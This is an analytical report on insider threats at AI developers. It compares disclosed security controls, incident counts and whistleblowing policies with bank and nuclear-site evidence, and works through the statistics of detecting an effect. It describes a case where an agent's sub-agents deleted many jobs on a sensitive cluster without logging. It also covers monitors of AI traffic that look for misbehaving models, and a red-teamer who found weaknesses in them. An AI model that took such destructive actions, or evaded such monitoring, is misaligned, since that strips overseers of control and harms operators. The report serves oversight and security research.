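| Case | Role | Alleged or proven act | Status in December 2026 | Safety-relevant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Software engineer | Stole trade secrets about AI infrastructure | Convicted of theft, appealing; espionage convictions overturned | No |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer | Hid a recording device | Charged, pleaded not guilty | No, on present evidence |
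| Xuechen Li, xAI | Senior engineer | Took confidential information | Civil allegation by employer | No, on present evidence |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Intern | Interfered with model training | Dismissed and sued by employer | Yes, if the employer is right |
| Grok, February 2025 | Employee | Changed a deployed chatbot's instructions | Company's statement | Yes, though authorisation is unclear |
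| Grok, May 2025 | Probably an employee | Changed a deployed chatbot's instructions | Company's statement | Yes, if the company is right |
| Three researchers, OpenAI | Safety researchers | Broke information-handling policies | Dismissed; they dispute it | No |

The narrow count below includes only safety-relevant insider incidents. The wide count includes any deliberate misconduct by an insider against an AI developer, with the three OpenAI dismissals counted as one incident.

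| Evidence required | Narrow count | Wide count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal conviction | 0 | 1 |
| Conviction or criminal charge | 0 | 2 |
| Any of these, or an accusation by the company | 3 | 6 |
| The same, plus the disputed dismissals | 3 | 7 |

The choice of evidence affects the count more than the choice of definition does. From the same public record, a strict researcher would report no safety-relevant incidents and a lenient one would report three. The wide count would fall if Alfozan were acquitted or a court ruled in Li's favour, and it could include no convictions if Ding appealed successfully.

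xAI accounts for two of the three narrow cases and three of the six undisputed wide ones. It would be a mistake to conclude that its staff are the least honest. Grok answers people in public on X, where thousands of users can spot a strange reply, and xAI chose to sue a former engineer when another company might have settled quietly. Both raise the number of incidents on record without raising the number that occur.

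These counts are minimums. The wide count would include contractors who misused unreleased models and employees who traded on confidential news, but companies can deal with such people without telling anyone.

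## What AI developers disclose about controls and staff

To test whether controls or staff ethics predict insider misconduct, researchers would need to measure both and count incidents. Several bank controls have close counterparts at AI developers, and a developer could measure most of these today from its own records. Outsiders have the companies' own descriptions of some controls, but hardly any figures on vetting, rule-breaking or how many people can access the model weights.

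### Bank controls and their counterparts

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed ten security controls that protect its model weights. The table matches the usual bank controls with the nearest measures that Anthropic has described.

| Bank control | Nearest counterpart | Anthropic's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-person approval | A second employee approves access to weights | In place, some details withheld |
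| Limits | Caps on how fast data can leave sensitive systems; limits on where staff can store weights | In place |
| Separation of duties | Compulsory code review; no standing access to weights | Planned in October 2024 |
| Transaction records | Central logs, with software that looks for unusual activity | In place, but not for all internal AI use |
| Audit | Outside review of risk reports | A company trust can request it |
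| Compulsory leave | None | Not on its lists |

The entry on separation of duties comes from a non-binding plan that Anthropic (2026) reproduces in a history of its safety policy. The plan also included clearance levels for staff, fake model weights as bait for thieves, and regular sweeps of offices for listening devices. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that many of the planned measures were already in place, but did not say which ones.

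Only some of the ten controls would hinder an employee who wants to steal weights. Hardware login keys, approved laptops, hourly logins and approved network locations mainly stop outsiders who have stolen a password, since an employee already has a key and a laptop and works from an approved location. Two-person approval, the storage limits, central monitoring and the cap on data transfers are more relevant to employee theft.

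The usefulness of the transfer cap depends on its rate, which Anthropic doesn't publish. A two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. A tight cap would give security staff a day or two to notice the theft, but it would achieve little if nobody was watching.

Anthropic's monitoring of internal AI use has large gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the company's second risk report, describes automated monitors that read samples of internal AI traffic. They read a quarter of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic in which models use software tools. The monitors look for misbehaving models, but an employee's misuse of a model would probably leave traces in the same records.

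An earlier version of the monitoring caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, according to Anthropic's February report. This is one of the few published figures resembling a detection rate. But in traffic sampled at 0.2%, a monitor that good would catch only about one in 550 single acts. The simulated attacks also came from AI models, so the result may not hold for a person who knows how the monitoring works.

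Outside audits have barely covered insider risk. In May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February report, the one on the risks of automating AI research. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

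The trust is also Anthropic's closest equivalent to a bank's independent risk function. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 share-offering filing, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A board chosen this way is better placed to investigate a chief executive than one the chief executive controls. But a trust that receives briefings and reads risk reports can't do a risk department's daily work, such as questioning why an engineer needs access to model weights.

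### Practices at other developers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security describes practices common to the Forum's members, which are companies that develop frontier AI. The Forum drew it up from what its members have published and from discussions with their security experts. Many of its recommendations would be familiar to a bank:

- Each person gets only the access that the job requires.
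- Security-critical tasks need two or more administrators.
- No single person or team can carry out an operation that affects the whole system.
- The company keeps accurate records of who has access to what, and monitors staff for unusual behaviour.
- Staff get training on insider threats, partly so that they hold each other to account.

The Forum also suggests independent security audits, even where no law requires them. It doesn't mention background checks or compulsory leave in its section on insiders. It notes that some recommendations may not suit every firm and doesn't say which companies follow which practices, so membership isn't evidence that a developer has a particular control.

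Some developers' statements about insiders are only goals. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's safety framework, which says safeguards must withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. A researcher can't count that as a control, because it doesn't specify what anyone has to do. xAI's promise of tighter review after the May 2025 change to Grok's instructions was more specific. It shows that the company saw a gap, but not that it closed it.

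Counting how often a developer mentions insiders would be no better than counting mentions of "operational risk" in banks' annual reports. Anthropic would probably score well on such a count because it publishes long risk reports, which also cover its own failures.

### Insiders outside Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic protects its more capable models under a standard called ASL-3. In February 2026 the company said the standard covers most attackers without state backing, including criminals, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders". It does not cover sophisticated insiders, because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

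Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so even an unskilled engineer with access to such a system counts as sophisticated. The standard therefore leaves out the employees best placed to steal weights. They still need a colleague's approval to get access, but Anthropic doesn't claim this would be enough to stop them.

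According to Anthropic, until May 2025 the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025 the company extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general, and later that month it released its first model under the standard. Anthropic was right to disclose the weakness rather than hide it, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

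*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope and says that no frontier developer currently meets the standard of protecting against them. It again lists ten controls, but blacks out caveats on six without identifying which six. Readers can therefore tell that most of the controls have some weakness, but not whether two-person approval is one of the six.

Anthropic recommends stronger protection against insiders for the industry than it has achieved itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company's February 2026 policy calls on all developers to protect themselves against insiders, including the chief executive. thezvi's later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for "concerning behavior by insiders", both human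 and AI. thezvi thinks the company is not close to completing its planned safeguards.

### RAND's security levels

The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, based on the strongest attacker a company could expect to withstand. According to *Security*, a conference talk by Thiergart (2025), a company at level 1 can resist amateurs, one at level 3 can resist insider threats and fairly advanced criminal groups, and one at level 5 can resist a foreign state's hackers even if it is a priority target for them.

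RAND has since extended the scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, describe what each level would require:

- Levels 1 and 2 consist of basic security and ordinary industry practice.
- Level 3 adds a formal insider-threat programme and a system for classifying sensitive information.
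- Levels 4 and 5 may require vetting to government standards, isolated workplaces, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

Insights are harder to protect than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could readily exploit people and weak procedures. A careless remark at a conference can reveal an important technique, and a cap on data transfers would not prevent this. Their main proposal is to divide information so that few people know everything.

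The files Linwei Ding took from Google were documents that many engineers might need for their work. Two-person approval is practical for model weights because few people need to copy them, but requiring it for every technical document would soon bring a company to a halt.

The scale would give each developer a number from 1 to 5, but it has at least two problems as a predictor. RAND offers it as a description of what security would take, and does not grade companies. Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people working towards level 5, estimated in May 2025 from her own dealings with most leading laboratories that they were between levels 2 and 3. If she was right, the developers differed too little for the levels to explain much about their incidents. Ellul and Yerramilli's index of risk management had the same weakness once every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer.

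Developers can't simply copy how governments vet staff. Thiergart says US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens. She also thinks the strict division of information in government programmes would reduce productivity too much. *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on more than 20 experts and leaders, lists vetting adapted to AI companies as something that still needs work.

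### Indicators for regulators

Delaney and colleagues propose that developers give regulators periodic reports on the risks from models they use internally. Each report would cover a dishonest insider's means, motive and opportunity.

To assess insiders' means of causing harm, developers would test how much an internal model helps someone make a biological, chemical or cyber weapon, compared with publicly available models. They would also test whether it refuses harmful requests from their own employees. These tests could show how much harm an insider might do, but they can't predict which company's staff will misbehave.

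The evidence on motive is closer to the bank research:

- how the company checks people's backgrounds before hiring them for high-risk jobs
- any cases of staff or contractors breaking security rules, whether or not they meant harm
- how the company identifies and deals with people whose behaviour causes concern
- how many people it flagged in the period, as far as employment and privacy law allow

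Rule-breaking is probably the most promising of these. It should be much more common than theft of weights, so a company could have enough cases to analyse. At banks, the frequency of past losses helps predict future losses, and security violations might be similarly predictive at AI developers. But nobody has shown that engineers who ignore security rules are more likely to steal.

The number of people flagged is harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number as reassuring if vetting is thorough and deterrents are strong. Suppose two developers each have 3,000 staff, and one flags 2 people a year while the other flags 20. The first developer's staff might be more honest, or nobody there might be checking for misconduct. If regulators rewarded low numbers, companies would have a reason to check less.

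On opportunity, the proposed report would include the rules on who can use internal models and roughly how many employees and contractors have each type of access. It would count separately who can query a model, who can retrain it, who can access its weights, and who can use versions without the usual safety filters. The count for weights would include people with access to retired models that are still highly capable.

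These counts would be among the easiest figures to obtain, since a company that controls access must already have a list of who has it. They would also be among the most useful, because they measure how many people have the opportunity to misuse that access. If a developer with 3,000 employees let only 60 of them reach its weights, dividing thefts of weights by all 3,000 would give a rate 50 times lower than dividing by the 60, which would make its staff look more honest.

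Contractors can make up most of the people with access to a developer's models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions roughly 50,000 people who rated or tested Anthropic's models for outside suppliers and would not appear in a count of Anthropic's employees. Only the suppliers had vetted them, and they could use the models but not copy the weights.

Delaney and colleagues also ask for details of logging, training against manipulation and coercion, confidential channels for staff who think someone is targeting them, and tests in which people pose as malicious insiders. They acknowledge that their proposals on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

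### Confidential filing

Delaney and colleagues want developers to send information on insiders to regulators in a separate, confidential annex, because a dishonest employee could use a public description of vetting, access rules and monitoring to get around them. They point out that companies rarely publish the results of security tests for the same reason.

The argument for secrecy is convincing for details such as which systems lack logging, but weaker for totals. A thief would gain little from knowing that 60 people can access the model weights, or that the company recorded 35 security violations last year. Publishing such totals would let outsiders compare developers, although a company might worry that if few people have access, foreign spies could use the number to narrow down whom to recruit.

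Regulators can study records that companies file confidentially, as the Federal Reserve has done with banks' loss records. AI regulators could do the same if they collected the figures in a standard form and had staff to analyse them.

### Reporting and audit laws

Two state laws and a European code already deal with risks from developers' internal use of AI, and a third state has passed a similar law.

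| Rule | Applies from | Deadlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | For companies that sign it | Incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

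The Californian and European deadlines come from Delaney and colleagues, and New York's comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to the same source, the New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

The California and New York laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Developers must also report on these internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the plan to describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from "internal or external parties". Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard. A developer must follow its plan, but one with weak controls against insiders could comply by describing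 them accurately.

SB 53 as enacted requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft or alteration of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft before anyone had used the weights might not have to report it. None of the three safety-relevant insider incidents on record is known to have injured anyone, so similar acts in California would probably go unreported. The reports will therefore give researchers a poor count of insider misconduct, even if every company obeys the law.

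The EU code requires companies that sign it to protect themselves against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. They must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. The office could therefore compare the written controls of every company that has signed, which no outside researcher can do.

Illinois's SB 315 may add the most useful evidence. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could check whether a second person actually approves each request for model weights, and could ask to see refused requests. How much the audits reveal about insiders will depend on what the auditors examine and how much of it becomes public.

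Auditors also lack an agreed method. *AI Security Priorities* ranks developing audit protocols for AI companies seventh in importance among the tasks it considers. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in the recommendation, which they disclose.

### Channels for raising concerns

Tips exposed more frauds than any other method in the ACFE survey of fraud examiners, so a developer's reporting channels could affect how many incidents it discovers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI, scored companies' written whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The table shows the overall scores from November 2025 and three of the items behind them.

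| Company | Overall | Who the policy protects | Access to the policy | Information on reporting outside the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have almost the same overall score for different reasons. OpenAI's policy was easy to find but protected fewer kinds of people, while Anthropic's covered everyone on the institute's list but was not public. If only one of these features encourages people to report misconduct, the overall score will be a poor predictor.

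Some scores are also out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that Anthropic told the institute its policy was not public. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an updated policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting those who report them. The update gives staff more reporting channels and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach.

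Staff may not trust the reporting channels that a developer's written policies describe. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. The Information reports that until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep shares they had already earned. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against whistleblower protection laws, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now require such protections.

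### Surveys of staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit organisation, has designed an anonymous survey much like a bank's culture survey. It invites staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about concerns they could raise, what stops people from speaking up, and how their employer handles complaints. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it. AIWI's description gives no results, sample size or response rate, whereas the survey of bank staff in Ghana, though flawed, reported how many people replied.

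It is difficult to keep outsiders from posing as employees in an anonymous survey. AIWI includes simple questions that only people inside these companies should be able to answer, and it looks for inconsistent responses. Even among real employees, dissatisfied staff may be more likely to take part. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies. This may make people more candid, but it also means the results can't show whether developers with a better culture have fewer incidents.

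AIWI has also interviewed current and former employees, and reports in *Call on AI Companies*, its campaign for developers to publish their policies, that many don't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. This would be a serious warning if it were typical, but "many" doesn't specify what share of employees this is, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may trust their employers less than their colleagues do. AIWI also reports that no major developer publishes data on how well its channels work.

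Open letters are even harder to use as measurements. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatures show that people at competing companies share a concern about the pace of AI, but they don't measure how honest the signatories are or whether they would report a colleague for copying weights. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes an earlier report for the US government that also found deep concern about safety among laboratory staff. Worry about an employer's products might even lead a few people to break its rules.

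### Written policies and working controls

Most of this evidence measures what companies have written down. The Future of Life Institute bases its grades largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It also sends companies a questionnaire, which five of nine completed in summer 2026; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. AIWI says its ratings cover only how open companies are about their whistleblowing policies, not whether the policies work.

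The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A researcher who used only the policy score would give Meta credit for a reporting channel that its staff might be afraid to use.

A company can also be wrong about its own controls. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on traffic from the outside suppliers' 50,000 workers from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped any record being kept of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found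 no evidence of worrying misuse. But when it published its February 2026 risk report, the filters had been off for this traffic for about nine months and the company had not noticed.

In another case from the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent a task on a highly sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered this because the jobs were missing. It believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this without a record. No person seems to have meant harm, but an employee who wanted to sabotage training or copy files could have used the same gap in logging.

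The best evidence of how well a control works in practice comes from people who try to defeat it. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. This exercise tested whether the monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Delaney and colleagues propose similar tests for insiders. For example, a trusted employee could try to copy a harmless file as large as the model weights, to measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

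## What a test at AI developers would need

To test whether AI developers with better controls or more honest staff have fewer insider incidents, researchers would have to count far more incidents than the three safety-relevant ones on the public record. They would also have to estimate how many incidents each developer misses. Having a trusted employee try to copy a harmless file would only test whether one developer's alarms work. Even with enough data on incidents, the relationship might differ from the one at banks, because some people who would steal or sabotage an AI model aren't after money.

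### How many incidents

Suppose two groups of developers have the same number of staff-years, but one has weak controls and the other has strong controls that halve the rate of incidents. With only a few incidents, a researcher couldn't tell whether a difference between the groups was due to the controls or to luck. If the groups had equal rates, three incidents would all fall in the same group one time in four. A result would need at least six incidents to pass the usual 5% test, and with exactly six, all of them would have to fall in the same group.

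Researchers usually plan for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. This gives them an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting one, in either direction, if there is none. The number of incidents follows in four steps:

1. Call the expected number of incidents a in Group A and b in Group B. If controls halve the rate, b/a is 0.5, and its natural logarithm is −0.693.
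2. If incidents happen independently, the variance of the measured logarithm is about 1/a + 1/b. Because b is half of a, this comes to 3/a.
3. The measured value must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the test. For it to pass 80% of the time, the true value must be another 0.84 standard errors away, which makes 2.80.
4. The standard error can therefore be at most 0.693/2.80, or about 0.2475. Squaring this gives 3/a = 0.0613, so a is about 49 and b is about 24.

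The test needs about 73 incidents in all. Smith and Morrow's formula, given in *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*, compares the rates instead of their logarithms and gives a total of 71. According to *Sample Size Determination for Comparing Two Poisson Rates*, an exact test guarantees the planned power but needs somewhat more data than such approximations.

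The same steps work for other effects. If R is Group B's rate divided by Group A's, then

incidents needed = 7.85 × (1 + R)² / (R × (ln R)²)

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

| True reduction in the rate | Incidents needed |
| --- | --- |
| 75% | 26 |
| 50% | 73 |
| 25% | 390 |
| 10% | 2,800 |
| 6.6% | 6,700 |

The 6.6% in the last row is Curti, Fauver and Mihov's estimate of the reduction in a bank's losses from better workforce policies. It measures money lost, not the number of incidents, so here it only indicates the scale of the problem. Even the 5,254 internal frauds in their records of 26 large banks would fall short of 6,700.

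### How long the count would take

Bank records give a rough idea of how often incidents might occur. The retail banking figures that Paredes and Vega used average about 17 internal frauds above €20,000 per bank per year, or about 21 after allowing for banks that joined or left during the period. The banks had between about 10,000 and 140,000 employees each in 2006. If the average was 50,000, there were between 0.3 and 0.4 frauds a year per 1,000 staff. The Federal Reserve's records suggest a similar rate. They average about 16 frauds a year per bank, which would be 0.5 per 1,000 staff at a bank with the median staff of 32,000. The true rate for these banks is probably lower, because a few very large banks raise the average number of frauds and also push the average number of staff above the median.

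Suppose five frontier developers have 4,000 staff each, 2% of whom can access model weights, and AI staff offend at 0.4 per 1,000 a year, roughly the rate at the banks. These figures are assumptions, and the headcounts are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| People counted | Number | Incidents a year | Years to reach 73 | Years to reach 6,700 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All staff | 20,000 | 8 | 9 | 840 |
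| Staff with access to weights | 400 | 0.16 | 460 | 42,000 |

The row for all staff is useful only if the study counts a type of misconduct that is about as common as a €20,000 bank fraud. Thefts of model weights are presumably much rarer, and only people with access to the weights could commit them.

At such rates, a record with no incidents is weak evidence of safety. A developer with 4,000 staff and no recorded incidents in two years has 8,000 staff-years of data. With 95% confidence, this rules out only rates of recorded incidents above about 0.37 per 1,000 staff-years, which is close to the rate at banks.

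The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* notes that this is often implausible because one event may change the rate of later ones. Misconduct that spreads between coworkers, as it seems to among financial advisers, would violate this assumption. Ten engineers who learned from the same colleague to evade the same rule provide less information than ten who acted separately.

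Companies also differ for reasons unrelated to their controls. A formula by Keene, which *Misspecification of at‐risk periods and distributional assumptions in estimating COPD exacerbation rates* applies to flare-ups of lung disease, accounts for such differences. If developers' underlying incident rates typically differ from their group's average by half, a study would need at least nine developers in each group to detect a halved rate, however many incidents each one had. The Future of Life Institute sent its 2026 questionnaire to only nine companies. Comparing companies is therefore unlikely to work, and researchers would do better to compare teams within the same company.

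### Incidents that nobody detects

The number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the detection rate. Many controls, such as logging and audits, should change both.

| | True incidents | Detection rate | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new controls | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| After the new controls | 10 | 60% | 6 |

Here the controls prevent half of all incidents, yet the number of recorded incidents stays the same. If the controls also raised detection to 90%, recorded incidents would rise from six to nine, and the controls would appear to do harm. Collecting more data wouldn't solve this, because a study with thousands of incidents would only measure the same misleading ratio more precisely.

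Research on corporate misconduct suggests that detection rates can be low. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* notes that the US government does not measure corporate crime rates, although it does for most other types of crime. The paper instead used reports of suspicious financial activity, consumer complaints and whistleblower complaints, and found that all three had increased over a decade. But people may have become more willing to complain, so the increase doesn't prove that misconduct became more common.

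Soltes (2019) found in *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct* that companies know about far more misconduct than the public does. Three large multinationals let him analyse their confidential records for 2017. They had about 96,000 employees each on average, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*, and had confirmed an average of 128 cases each. The most inclusive public database listed two cases per company, so the internal count was 64 times as high.

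Three companies that agree to share their records may not be typical, so Soltes checked their results against figures from NAVEX, the largest provider of corporate hotlines. NAVEX's clients received 1.4 reports per 100 employees. Of these reports, 18.5% alleged corporate misconduct, and the clients confirmed half of the allegations. For a company with 96,000 employees, this comes to 124 confirmed cases a year, close to the 128.

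Most of these cases would not count as internal fraud at a bank. Soltes's abstract calls them financial misconduct, but only 34 of the 128 were bribery or accounting fraud. The other 94 included environmental violations and abuses of workers' rights. The comparison still shows how little a public database can reveal, and even the companies' own records omit any misconduct that went undiscovered.

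Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that undiscovered share by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in 2001, these companies had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them much more closely. Before the scandal, they had been no more likely than other companies to misreport their finances. The researchers counted only frauds that began before the scandal, so the extra scrutiny could expose these frauds but not deter them.

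Suppose this scrutiny exposed fraud at 9% of former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 3% of other companies. If both groups committed equal amounts of fraud, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of it, because the extra scrutiny must have missed some too. The researchers' best estimate from the real data was also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

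The cases are mostly allegations that a company defrauded its investors, and few reached a court verdict. Suspicion of Andersen's clients may also have led people to make weak accusations against them, which would make ordinary detection look worse than it was. The idea is still useful for AI developers. If a regulator inspected a few randomly chosen teams much more closely than the rest, the difference in discovered violations would show how much ordinary monitoring misses.

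Internal reports are also hard to interpret, because a company that receives many could have more misconduct or more employees willing to speak up. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less.

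*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Companies whose use of the reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% lower settlements. The two researchers believe that reports help managers deal with problems early. However, the heavier users were also more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed, so well-run companies may simply attract more reports and fewer lawsuits. Under either explanation, a regulator who treated a high number of reports as a sign of dishonest staff would often penalise the wrong developer.

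### How AI insiders may differ from dishonest bankers

The bank evidence mostly concerns people who wanted money. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes insiders with a wider range of motives at nuclear plants, intelligence agencies, armed forces and similar organisations. In 1982, for example, Rodney Wilkinson set off explosives on a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant before it had started operating. He was working with the African National Congress, which opposed white rule. Better pay or a kinder manager probably would not have changed his mind.

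Many insiders have mixed motives. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst, spied for Russia partly for money, but an official review also listed low self-esteem, a fascination with espionage and a belief that he could "get away with it". Controls could have changed that belief, even if nothing could have changed his other motives. The evidence on how banks treat their staff is therefore less likely to apply to AI developers than the evidence on controls.

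The harm is also distributed differently. A large bank suffers several internal frauds per quarter and survives them, so halving their number saves roughly half of what they cost. At a nuclear plant or an AI developer, one act can do more harm than all the others combined. *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, published by the US think tank CSIS, reports that Wilkinson's sabotage delayed the plant by 18 months at an estimated cost of 500 million rand. The theft of a single copy of a frontier model's weights could do more damage.

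This difference would affect how to interpret any count of incidents. Suppose a control cuts minor rule-breaking at a developer from 100 cases a year to 50 but does not stop the one employee who copies the model's weights. Total incidents fall by about half, from 101 to 51, but nearly all of the harm remains.

Executives who can override controls are a problem at both banks and AI developers. Bunn and Sagan report that some nuclear guards patrolled with unloaded guns, apparently because shift managers wanted to avoid accidental shots. John Deutch handled highly sensitive classified information on an insecure computer connected to the internet while he was director of the CIA. Banks, however, also have outside examiners who can demand changes. A rule that binds only junior staff might predict their behaviour well but miss the most dangerous insiders, so researchers studying AI developers should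 record whether a control applies to the chief executive and how often somebody grants an exception.

Principled employees could even reverse the relation between ethics and incidents. An honest researcher who learns that the company skipped a safety test may feel obliged to tell a journalist, while a less scrupulous colleague says nothing. Suppose two developers of equal size both skip tests:

| | Developer with more principled staff | Developer with less principled staff |
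| --- | --- | --- |
| Thefts for personal gain | 1 | 3 |
| Leaks to warn the public | 5 | 0 |
| All deliberate breaches | 6 | 3 |

A researcher who counts every breach would conclude that principled staff are twice as likely to misbehave, but one who counts only thefts would conclude the opposite. Financial advisers with more ethics training were more likely to leave firms before a scandal, which suggests that such people react to misconduct around them.

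Some of the problem remains even if researchers leave out leaks. Bunn and Sagan mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control computer of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania to draw attention to its poor security and earn a reward. If an AI engineer altered a public chatbot to prove that nobody was checking, that would count as a safety-relevant insider incident whatever the motive. Researchers would need to record the apparent motive separately and report results with and without such cases.

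### What should carry over from banks

The strongest reason to expect a similar relation is that controls limit the opportunity for misconduct. If copying model weights requires a second person's approval, the rule obstructs both a spy and an employee in debt. The rule may be less effective against the spy, who may try harder and have expert help, but it would be surprising if it had no effect. Delaney and colleagues argue that a developer's safety case must allow for insiders who work with a foreign intelligence service. A second approver then needs to resist bribery and threats as well as notice an odd request.

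In 2004, thieves used threats to get past a two-person rule at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault would open only if two managers worked together. They kidnapped the families of two managers, forced the managers to help and took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. A bank or an AI developer could reduce the risk of such coercion by choosing the second approver at random and delaying unusual requests.

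Influence between coworkers should also carry over to AI developers, mostly as shared carelessness about security rules. In 2012 three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, where the US stores bomb-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but no guard checked for some time. A new alarm system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and everyone had got used to it. Bunn and Sagan blame the site's culture more than any individual guard.

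Software that flags hundreds of innocent downloads a day could have the same effect on a developer's security team. So could rules that staff consider pointless, because employees who routinely break them may become more relaxed about important ones. Bunn and Sagan quote one security expert's guess that at least 30% of a large organisation's security rules are useless or harmful.

Minor violations might predict serious ones, much as frequent past losses predicted higher future losses at the banks that Curti and Migueis studied. But the prediction was relatively weak for internal fraud, so many careless violations on a team may not mean that one of its members is likely to steal.

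Bunn and Sagan describe a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical industries. In that study, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or colleagues with their behaviour, and 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. But like the bank case files, the study had no comparison group of employees who did no harm.

### Nuclear sites as a rival comparison

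In some respects, nuclear sites resemble AI developers more closely than banks do. They have a small amount of material that is extremely valuable to a hostile state, and rely on expert staff whom they regard as a loyal elite. Bunn (2023) writes that insiders committed or assisted nearly all nuclear thefts whose circumstances are known, and were responsible for nearly all known sabotage of nuclear facilities.

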